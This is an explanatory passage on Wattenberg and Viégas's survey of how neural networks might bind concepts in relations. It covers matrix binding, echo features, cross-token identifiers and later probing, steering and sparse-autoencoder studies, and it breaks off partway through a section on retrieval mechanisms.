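# Relational Composition in Neural Networks: Wattenberg and Viégas's 2024 survey

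## What the paper asks, and what a sum of features cannot express

Relational composition means combining concepts in a way that preserves the relation between them, such as which of two animals is sitting on the other. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Harvard computer scientists Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey ways a neural network might do this. They argue that several of these ways would mislead the methods researchers now use to look inside such networks.

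Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. Suppose a network represents the scene as a vector (a list of numbers), formed by adding a vector d for "duck" to a vector c for "capybara". A duck on a capybara is then d + c, and a capybara on a duck is c + d, which is the same vector because the order of addition makes no difference. Adding a third vector o for "on top of" does not help, because d + c + o still fits both scenes. No part of the network that receives only this sum can recover which animal is on top, because identical inputs give identical outputs, however complicated the computation.

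Colours and shapes raise the same difficulty. If a network adds up the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", the sum is the same for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. Neuroscientists and psychologists have long studied this in the brain as the binding problem.

Language models regularly answer questions about who did what to whom, so they must represent such relations in some form other than a plain sum of concept vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas ask what that form might be and whether a researcher with the usual tools would find it.

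### Features as directions

The networks the paper discusses are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers in that vector at a given layer are the token's activations.

What do the activations mean? A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a layer encodes information as a weighted sum:

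x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is the activation vector. Each vᵢ is a feature vector, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or property, and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. The hypothesis would account for the arithmetic on word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Wattenberg co-wrote, points out that the features may still be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear.

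Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas treat features as a mathematical abstraction, which is enough for their arguments. Their intuition is that a feature is a unit of data useful for later computation. It may describe the input ("apple"), an intermediate step, or the output the network is preparing ("open mouth").

To read a coefficient back out of x, one takes the inner product of x with the feature vector in question. If all the feature vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other, then x·vⱼ = aⱼ exactly. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The proposed way out is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal. The inner product then picks up an error:

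x·vⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), with the sum running over every i other than j

The extra term is interference from the other features, and its size depends on how many are active at once. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions have an inner product of around 0.01 in magnitude. With 100 other features active at strength one, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1, so a coefficient of one is still easy to read. With 100,000 active, they add up to about 3, which is too large for the coefficient to be read. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any given input.

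Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this. In one experiment, they trained a model to compress 20 features into five numbers and then recover all 20. When the features were dense, the model kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. This depended on a non-linear step at the output, which sets negative numbers to zero and so can filter out small amounts of interference. A purely linear model never stored more than five. These were toy models trained on synthetic data, and the team thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

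### The promise of a catalogue

If a network stores its features in superposition, many features share each neuron, so inspecting neurons one at a time may not reveal the features. Researchers use dictionary learning to try to recover them without labels. They search for a set of vectors whose sparse sums reproduce the activations, and hope that these are the network's own feature vectors. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one.

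An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes the strength of each learned unit, or latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, so most latents stay silent on most inputs. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i. Training minimises

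‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

on average over many tokens. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second charges for every active latent, and the number λ sets the price. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and gives it a name.

By the spring of 2024 this seemed to be working on a large scale. That May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three SAEs that a team at Anthropic had trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The largest had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in computer code, or to deception. Eight months earlier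 the same group had been working with a one-layer model, and a major worry had been that the method would not scale. The team now found that the training loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power.

These results fell short of a complete catalogue of what a network represents, though it was easy to imagine a bigger dictionary filling in the gaps. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have left a good deal out. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that none of them became active over a sample of ten million tokens, so the working dictionary held closer to 12 million entries than 34 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

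The difficulty that Wattenberg and Viégas raise would remain even if engineering solved those problems. An SAE's decoder has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, so it describes any activation vector as a list of latents with their strengths. If the list for the duck on the capybara contains "duck", "capybara" and "on top of", it fits a capybara on a duck equally well. Either the list also encodes which animal is on top in some less obvious form, or that information is missing.

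### An objection from 1988

The two scenes would get different sums if the network had separate features for "duck on top" and "duck underneath", and likewise for the capybara. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticized neural networks as models of the mind, examined this fix in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), using sentences as examples.

The proposal they considered represents "John loves Mary" as the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This works for one sentence at a time, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" give the same six features. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but the system would then need about as many basic features as the language has sentences. To show how many that is, they cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed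 twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. They also object that "John-subject" and "John-object" would have nothing in common inside such a system, because the shared name appears only in the theorist's labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's wider objection concerned systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They argued that the natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged differently. Neural networks, as they understood them, had no such parts, and so could account for the ability only by implementing a conventional symbol system.

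Some replies to the challenge were binding schemes, which are ways of marking which items belong together. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, multiplied each feature of a variable (a role such as "subject") by each feature of the value that fills it. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, listed this scheme with several other models that people had offered as answers, and thought it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

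That dispute was about what neural networks could do in principle. Trained networks now handle relations well enough to be useful, so researchers can look inside them to find out which of the old proposals, if any, describes the mechanism that training produced.

### Three families, two failures and eight proposals

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss three families of candidates. In the first, the network multiplies a feature vector by a matrix that depends on the feature's role, then adds the result to the rest. "Duck on top" and "duck underneath" are then different vectors related by a fixed rule, which supplies the connection that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing between "John-subject" and "John-object". The second family uses references across tokens, so one has to compare the vectors at two tokens, or follow a reference from one to the other, to find the relation. The third family, called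 vector symbolic architecture, uses products of vectors, as Smolensky's scheme did.

Anyone searching for features could therefore make two kinds of error. Echo features are false positives, in which several vectors look like separate concepts but represent the same concept in different roles. Dark matter is the false negative, information that a network holds but standard feature-finding methods miss.

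The paper is a conceptual survey and contains no experiments. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, acknowledge that these often assume idealised settings, and say they wrote the paper to call for the work that would settle the matter. They add that even finding no relational composition in neural networks would be an important theoretical result.

The paper appeared at a one-day workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted the workshop in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The organisers described it as the first academic workshop on the subject in their announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). It suited a paper of this sort, because the call for papers from ICML (2024) invited position pieces on questions such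 as what a feature is, as well as new results. Reviewing was double-blind, and the workshop was non-archival, so acceptance carried less weight than publication at the main conference would have. The organisers accepted 93 papers and gave prizes or honourable mentions to five, not including this one.

The paper closes with eight proposals for research:

1. Train small models on tasks that require relational composition, and see which mechanism they learn.
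2. Build synthetic versions of the proposed mechanisms and run dictionary learning on them.
3. Apply dictionary learning to the differences between token vectors, in search of features for relations.
4. Find out how widely networks use identifier vectors, which have no meaning of their own and which two tokens share when they belong together.
5. Look for echo features, for instance by testing whether a single linear transformation pairs up many redundant features.
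6. Investigate the predict/control discrepancy, the case where the best vector for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for changing it.
7. Test the behaviour of real models for signs of relational composition, which could at least warn researchers that dark matter exists.
8. Investigate whether real networks bind vectors in the manner of vector symbolic architectures.

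## Binding by matrices: slots, duplicate features and steering

One way to give a sum some order is to transform the vectors before adding them. Suppose x describes whatever is on top in a scene and y whatever is underneath. Choose two different matrices, A for the upper role and B for the lower one, and represent the ordered pair (x, y) by

r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now generally gives a different vector. Wattenberg and Viégas call this method additive matrix binding. It has gone by several names since at least 2008, when researchers used it to compute the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words.

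Four dimensions are enough to separate the duck on the capybara from the capybara on the duck. Let the duck be e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let B swap the first coordinate with the third and the second with the fourth. Then:

- duck on capybara: e₁ + Be₂ = e₁ + e₄ = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- capybara on duck: e₂ + Be₁ = e₂ + e₃ = (0, 1, 1, 0)

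The inner product of r with Ae₁, which is e₁, tests whether a duck is on top. It is 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second. The inner product with Be₁, which is e₃, tests whether one is underneath.

The same method works with many features in superposition. Write x = Σ aⱼvⱼ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ. The inner product that should return aᵢ is

⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = Σ aⱼ⟨Avⱼ, Avᵢ⟩ + Σ bⱼ⟨Bvⱼ, Avᵢ⟩

If A is orthogonal, it preserves lengths and angles, so the first sum is aᵢ plus the usual interference between features. If A and B are also random, each Bvⱼ is nearly at right angles to Avᵢ, and the second sum is small. So ⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ is close to aᵢ, and ⟨r, Bvᵢ⟩ is close to bᵢ for the same reason. Combining the vectors does add interference. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, with 100 features active in x and another 100 in y, the typical error rises from about 0.1 to about 0.14. With ten such vectors in the sum it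 is about 0.3, so if the list is long enough, its features can no longer be read out.

The vectors in this example also can't always distinguish scenes with two pairs of animals. If a duck is on a capybara and, beside them, another capybara is on another duck, adding the vectors for the two pairs gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A duck on a duck beside a capybara on a capybara gives the same sum. Fodor and Pylyshyn's role labels failed in the same way on two sentences at once. A transformer can avoid this by storing each pair at a different token.

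### Slots in the residual stream

For transformers, Wattenberg and Viégas extend the formula to

r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … + Aₖyₖ

Each matrix defines a "slot" where one part of the network can write data for another part to read later. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, work similarly. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of the vectors at that token and earlier ones, multiplies it by a fixed matrix A and adds the result to the token's residual stream. If the head puts all its weight on one earlier token with vector y, the current token's vector x becomes x + Ay. The residual stream then works as a communication channel between layers.

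In the additive model, the slots in this channel can overlap across the whole space and be distinguished only by being nearly orthogonal. A researcher could not then isolate a slot by selecting a block of dimensions.

Wattenberg and Viégas give three reasons why the analogy with attention is inexact. Real transformers include non-linear steps, such as activation functions and layer normalisation. A single head's matrix has low rank, so it maps many directions to zero, and a feature is preserved only if Avᵢ is about as long as vᵢ. Finally, training does not guarantee that the matrices of different heads are nearly orthogonal to each other or far from the identity. If A is close to the identity, x + Ay is close to x + y and the order is lost again.

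Data may also move after a layer has written it. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model. For any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, although they had expected it to stay active in later layers. This largely held after they corrected for changes of coordinates between layers, but latents stayed active across more layers in larger models. A slot may therefore be a less fixed storage location than the formula suggests.

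The same algebra can represent trees, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. Fix two random matrices and represent a parent with children c₁ and c₂ as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. If the first child is itself the parent of a and b, the whole tree becomes

M₁(M₁a + M₂b) + M₂c₂ = M₁M₁a + M₁M₂b + M₂c₂

The matrix product in front of each leaf encodes the path to it. Since M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, different positions get different vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas did not find this exact scheme in the literature, but they describe it as a linear version of the tree-shaped networks that were popular shortly before transformers. They suggest looking for it in real models, because attention heads can focus on grammatically related words.

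### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas use an idealised case to work out what an SAE would find in a network that binds this way. There are m concepts, with random feature vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and each concept is present in x with probability 1/m, independently of the others. Given enough samples of x, a capable dictionary-learning algorithm will recover the m vectors.

Now give the algorithm samples of z = x + Ay, where y follows the same distribution as x and is independent of it. Written out, each sample is

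z = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

This is still a sparse sum with independent coefficients, but it runs over 2m vectors. If A is random, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly orthogonal to the vᵢ, so the algorithm should return all of them:

{v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ}

Each vᵢ and its partner Avᵢ are echo features, which represent the same concept in different positions. In the four-dimensional example, the dictionary would have four entries for two animals. Lists of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and trees could produce one for every position a concept can occupy. An SAE's training objective does not include A, so the dictionary would list the copies as unrelated entries.

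A researcher who knew A could match the duplicate features up again, so the proposal is to look for a single linear map that relates them. The search needs many pairs, because in n dimensions some matrix will map any n linearly independent vectors to any n others. A good fit is informative only if the matrix also predicts pairs that were not used to fit it.

Wattenberg and Viégas point to a possible real example, an SAE from Kissane and colleagues that seemed to contain a large set of features for the token a model was about to predict. They also list a more direct check, dictionary learning on synthetic vectors of the form x + Ay, but nobody appears to have published it.

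### Why a good probe might steer badly

Echo features could also mislead someone trying to steer a model, that is, to change its output by adding a vector to its activations during a run. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that only adds information about the previous token:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Suppose the direction v marks toxic content before this layer. After the layer, v marks a toxic current token and Av marks a toxic previous token. A researcher then trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from the activations, using only the last token of each prompt. If that token is always a harmless word such as "the", v is absent there, so the probe learns to detect Av and may predict toxic text quite well.

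The researcher now subtracts Av from every token to make the output less toxic. Whether this works depends on how later layers use the two directions. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the toxicity of the next word is

T = 0.9⟨t, v⟩ + 0.1⟨t, Av⟩

Subtracting one unit of Av lowers T by only about 0.1, while subtracting one unit of v lowers it by about 0.9. But subtracting one unit of Av lowers the probe's score by a full unit, so the steering would look successful if judged by that score. The best steering vector combines v and Av in unequal amounts. Someone who had both vectors from an SAE would still need experiments to find the right mixture.

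This mismatch is the predict/control discrepancy. Wattenberg and Viégas cite four earlier reports of it, including one on truthfulness that they co-wrote. Echo features are only one possible cause, since a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its label. In the appendix, they suggest more specifically that probes may pick up features of the input rather than of the output. A toxicity probe might then rely on insults in the prompt, while the useful direction for steering is the one that leads the model to write an insult.

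Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe this kind of problem in SAEs. A latent that responds to an obvious concept may have a weak or unexpected effect on the output, and choosing latents by what activates them can miss the ones that produce the desired change. This fits the input–output explanation well but does not rule out echoes. If echoes are responsible, the same matrix should link the duplicate vectors for toxicity, sentiment and everything else that passes through the layer, whereas input and output features need not have a common link.

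### Evidence from small transformers

*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up from the Algoverse research fellowship, describes an experiment that responds directly to the survey. The fellows trained a small attention-only transformer with two layers and two heads per layer. Each prompt listed five to eight facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value, followed by a comma. A question then gave a relation and an entity, and the model learned to supply the value with 100% accuracy.

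The first layer divided the work between its heads. At each comma, one head wrote an "address" that identified the entity and relation, and the other wrote the value. Linear probes read all three with 100% accuracy. The fellows then averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs and tried to predict them with

address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R

where μ is a shared average, u_E depends only on the entity and v_R only on the relation. This accounted for 99.8% of the variance between pairs. The second layer compared the question with the addresses and attended to the right comma in every test prompt. To check that the model really used the addresses, the fellows copied the correct one onto the wrong fact and corrupted the original. The model's answer switched to the wrong fact's value.

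This is strong evidence for addition, at least in a toy model, but weaker evidence for matrices that depend on role, because entities and relations are different kinds of item and the network could tell them apart even in a plain sum. The split between the heads matches Ax + By more closely, since each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix.

The SAE results were less clear-cut. For every entity, relation and pair, the fellows picked the latent that identified it best and computed its F1 score. This score combines how often the latent is correct when active with the share of cases it detects, and a perfect latent scores 1.

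| Item | Where the SAE read it | Mean best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Entity–relation pair | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.195 |
| Value | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.958 |

An additive code should produce a latent for each entity and another for each relation, with no reason to expect one for each pair. The score for pairs can therefore be low even though a linear probe at the same place identified them perfectly. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from 100 entities and ten relations. A flawless latent for one entity would be active on ten different pairs, so if it were used to detect just one of them, it would be right a tenth of the time and score about 0.18. The score for pairs looks worst, but the scores for single entities and relations are a fairer test, and they also show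 a shortfall. One possible reason is that the SAE had 1,024 latents, probably far more than the number of entities and relations, so it could split a single entity or relation across several latents.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a matching set-up and the same figures for the probes and the additive fit. It also reports that the model still solved the task perfectly when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE had kept the addresses without giving each one its own clean latent. Neither account tests for echo features, which would mean checking whether one matrix pairs latents for the same item in different roles.

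Other small transformers encode order without a second direction for each concept. In *Order by Scale*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, an attention-only model encoded order through relative magnitude, as in r = αx + βy with α larger than β. Formally this is still Ax + By, where A and B are multiples of the identity. But αv and βv point in the same direction, so the argument for echo features no longer applies. A dictionary would need only one entry per concept, and the relative strengths of the entries' activations would encode the order.

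*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested SAEs on a toy model of this type, which had to copy pairs of items in order. The strength of one latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. Rescaling that latent swapped the order of 49.8% of all outputs, or 77.8% of those where it was active. Recording only whether the latent was on or off would have missed the relation.

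### Two slots in a large model

In April 2026, Bogdan and Lindsey found something closer to echo features in a full-sized language model. Their paper, *Slot Machines*, studies how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters in a text. They do not cite the survey, so their experiment is largely independent evidence, though they credit Chris Olah with the first ideas behind their method, and Olah had also commented on a draft of the survey.

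Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave", without relying on the word itself. They trained a probe to identify, at the end of each sentence, the traits of every character so far. The probe could learn several sets of weights, or slots, and choose among them. It was right 29.7% of the time with one slot and 47.0% with two. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. Adding a second slot improved accuracy by a similar amount in a much smaller Qwen model and in Llama-3.3-70B.

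The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" are different directions for the same trait, much as the echo argument predicts. However, one slot's vectors do not seem to be a simple rotation of the other's. A rotation preserves angles, so two traits with similar vectors in one slot should also have similar vectors in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey measured the similarity of every pair of traits within each slot and found a correlation of 0.34 between the two sets of similarities. An exact rotation would give 1.

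This is evidence against the orthogonal matrix of the idealised case, but not against additive matrix binding in general. An attention head's matrix is low-rank and can distort angles considerably. Probe weights are also imperfect estimates of the underlying feature vectors. With only 15 traits in a space of thousands of dimensions, some matrix would almost certainly fit, so a convincing test would need many more concepts.

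The two slots also had different effects on the model's answers. In one experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey gave the model a list of characters and asked who came after Alice. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to change what the following characters' tokens held about the character before them. The model's answer changed accordingly. The same kind of change had almost no effect when they asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. For those questions, the model relied on Alice's own tokens.

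This is close to the toxicity example. A probe on Bob's tokens can detect that Alice is tall, but changing that information does not change the model's answer about who is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey did not train an SAE, so they did not show that the two directions would appear as separate latents. They do warn that naming latents in the usual way, from the text immediately around the places where they are most active, could mislabel one that refers to the previous character.

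They also tested sentences that seem to force two pairs onto a single token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." As in the scene with two ducks and two capybaras, a list of the people and actions is not enough to tell who does what. Most models did poorly on these sentences, with Qwen3-32B barely above chance, although most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, were the most reliable on the combined sentences, but it is not known how they do it.

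### Measuring the gap between probing and steering

A study from November 2026 measured the predict/control discrepancy more systematically. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions in three models from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first took the average activation for texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and subtracted the average for texts without it. This gives the mean difference, Δμ, a common choice for steering. They then formed

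w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Σ describes how much activations vary among texts of the same class. When λ is very large, w_λ is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. That helps a probe, because such variation blurs the boundary between the classes.

Sadeghi and Becker tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. To make the steering comparison fair, they set the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer.

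The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, but the best probe and the best steering direction remained separate.

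These results show that the discrepancy exists, but they do not test the echo explanation, because Sadeghi and Becker did not examine SAE latents or look for duplicates. They attribute most of the discrepancy to variation within each class, which can make the two directions differ even if every concept has a single feature vector. To show that echoes contribute, someone would have to estimate the matrix from one set of concepts and use it to predict the best steering vector for a concept outside that set.

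## Binding across tokens: differences, pointers and identifiers

Additive matrix binding puts both members of a pair into one vector, so a researcher can in principle read the relation from a single token. But a transformer keeps a vector for every token, and it may encode the relation across two of them. Wattenberg and Viégas call these schemes multi-token mechanisms.

### Differences and distances

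In the simplest scheme, a relation is a fixed difference. The arithmetic on "king" and "queen" works because the two differ in roughly the way "man" and "woman" do. If b is the vector for a relation, then tᵢ ≈ tⱼ + b for every pair of tokens that stand in it. Linear relational embedding, which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001, adds a matrix:

tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

Both A and b depend only on the relation. The matrix helps when several items have the same relation to one thing. Paris and Lyon are both in France, so if the relation were only a fixed difference b, Paris + b and Lyon + b would have to be nearly equal, which would make the vectors for the two cities nearly equal too. Multiplying by A can remove whatever distinguishes the cities. Wattenberg and Viégas cite 2023 work, which Wattenberg co-wrote, suggesting that language models represent some relations between entities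 in roughly this way.

Those are lasting facts about the world. A relation that holds only within one sentence is closer to the duck on the capybara, and the survey's main example comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a matrix M, the same for every sentence, such that

‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the sentence's parse tree, which connects each word to the one it depends on grammatically.

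Squared distances can represent tree distances if each link is a step at right angles to the others, because the squared lengths then add up along the path by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, three words in a chain have tree distances of 1, 1 and 2. If they are placed at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their squared distances are also 1, 1 and 2. Ordinary distances would also work for this chain, with the words on a straight line, but they fail when the tree branches. Suppose a word has three dependents, each one link from it and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, the word would have to lie halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible. With squared distances, it can be at the origin and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

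The difference Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ can show which word depends on the other because it changes sign when the words are swapped, whereas a distance stays the same. Later work on BERT suggested that this difference also encodes the kind of relation, such as an adjective modifying a noun. This is why Wattenberg and Viégas proposed running dictionary learning on token differences.

No study seems to have done this by late 2026, though a few come close. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies the method to shifts between paired inputs, so it captures what changes from one text to another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) subtracts the steering vectors of two concepts, such as icy and boiling water, and compares the pattern of differences with that in another domain, such as temperatures in Celsius, but it does not use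 dictionary learning. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) reports dictionary entries that each specialise in one grammatical relation, but it analyses single token vectors and uses labels in training.

The proposal may also be harder than it sounds, because a dictionary trained on differences between token vectors might mostly rediscover the ordinary features. If each token vector is a sum of features, subtracting one from another cancels only the features they share. For "red duck", the result would contain "red" and a negative "duck" as well as anything that encodes the relation.

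### Pointers and identifiers

Software has other ways to connect two pieces of data, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that transformers may use versions of them. For example, the text "Alice lives in Paris; Bob lives in London" pairs each person with a city.

A pointer is a reference to a location. One token could carry the position of another:

r = tᵢ + A_r pⱼ

where pⱼ is the vector for position j and A_r is a matrix for the relation. Language models of this kind read from left to right, so the later token has to hold the pointer. If every word and punctuation mark is a token, Alice is token 1 and Bob is token 6. "Paris" would then carry A_r p₁, and "London" would carry A_r p₆.

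An identifier (ID) works like a customer number that appears in two database tables. The model adds the vector z₁ to both "Alice" and "Paris", and z₂ to both "Bob" and "London". To answer where Bob lives, it finds the city whose ID matches Bob's. Wattenberg and Viégas write the matching condition as A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ, where A_id is a low-rank matrix that extracts the ID.

Unlike the vector p₆, which refers to the sixth position in any text, z₂ has no meaning of its own. If the model swapped z₁ and z₂ throughout, it would still link Alice to Paris and Bob to London.

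### Swapping identifiers

The survey takes its evidence for identifiers from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They worked mainly with LLaMA-30B and prompts that might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lived. Feng and Steinhardt supposed that the activations for the k-th pair were sums:

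- at the name e: f(e) + b_E(k)
- at the country a: g(a) + b_A(k)

The name and the country have different vectors for the same ID, which is slightly looser than sharing a single z.

Nobody can observe b_A(k) directly, but its change from one pair to the next can be estimated. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second, averaging over 500 samples so that the countries themselves cancelled out. They added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second. If the model relies on IDs, it should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. They did the same for the names, and scored every answer against the original text:

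| Change to the activations | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two cities would have given a score of about one half. A score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect.

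In another test, they altered the model's position information until the two names had in effect swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model was not looking people up by token position.

The IDs also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in prompts with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then inserted replacements. IDs estimated from the same task restored accuracy to 0.88, those from a task about coloured shapes to 0.71, and those from a set of short biographies to 0.47. Every sufficiently large model they tried in the LLaMA and Pythia families used the mechanism, although they found a question format in which the model bound items differently.

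### The position that a circuit carries

As an example of pointers, the survey cites Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B lists of objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. Some heads gather information where the text first mentions the box. Others carry this information to the last token, where a final group uses it to attend to and retrieve the right object.

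To find out what information the heads passed on, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a prompt that asked about its third box into a prompt with different boxes and objects. The model then named the third object in the new prompt. The heads had therefore passed on the box's position rather than its label or contents. The same circuit recovered at least 88% of the performance of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

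This seems to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the names makes little difference. The results are compatible if "position" means a pair's place in the list, such as second, rather than a token number. Once the model has written "second" into the vectors at Bob and London, moving those tokens does not erase it. Prakash and colleagues had some early evidence that the position was relative to the list. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) recounts that, later in 2024, researchers found a low-rank subspace that encodes the order of the pairs. Patching along it changed how the model bound an entity.

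### What if identifiers are random?

Wattenberg and Viégas saw a problem for interpretability here. Distance was the only structure Feng and Steinhardt had found among the IDs. The model confused IDs that were close together but could tell distant ones apart. A model could therefore use effectively random vectors as IDs for each text, provided they were far enough apart.

Suppose a model gave each pair an ID that pointed in a new random direction in every text, within a ten-dimensional subspace. A linear probe trained on many texts could not learn to recognise the first pair, because that pair's IDs would average out to zero. Dictionary learning would not find the IDs either, because it finds directions that recur. An SAE might still cover the subspace to improve its reconstructions. Since latents cannot be negative, it would need about 20 of them, two for each dimension, pointing in opposite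 directions. Around half would be active whenever a token had an ID, and none would keep the same meaning from text to text.

Feng and Steinhardt's swap is evidence against the extreme version of this worry. The difference they added was an average over hundreds of samples. If the model had drawn new IDs for each text, that average would have been close to zero and adding it would have done nothing. But adding it reversed nearly every answer. The second pair must therefore have received roughly the same ID each time, at least in prompts built from one template. The transfer between tasks suggests that the IDs are also consistent beyond that template.

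### Three ways to find the right item

A list of two or three pairs is an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

Their main experiment can be shown with a short list: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. A second prompt rearranges the list so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and asks about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each possible mechanism then predicts a different reply:

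- **Positional:** the activations refer to the second group, so the model answers "jam".
- **Lexical:** they refer to Ann, so it answers "ale".
- **Reflexive:** they point directly to the word "pie", so it answers "pie".

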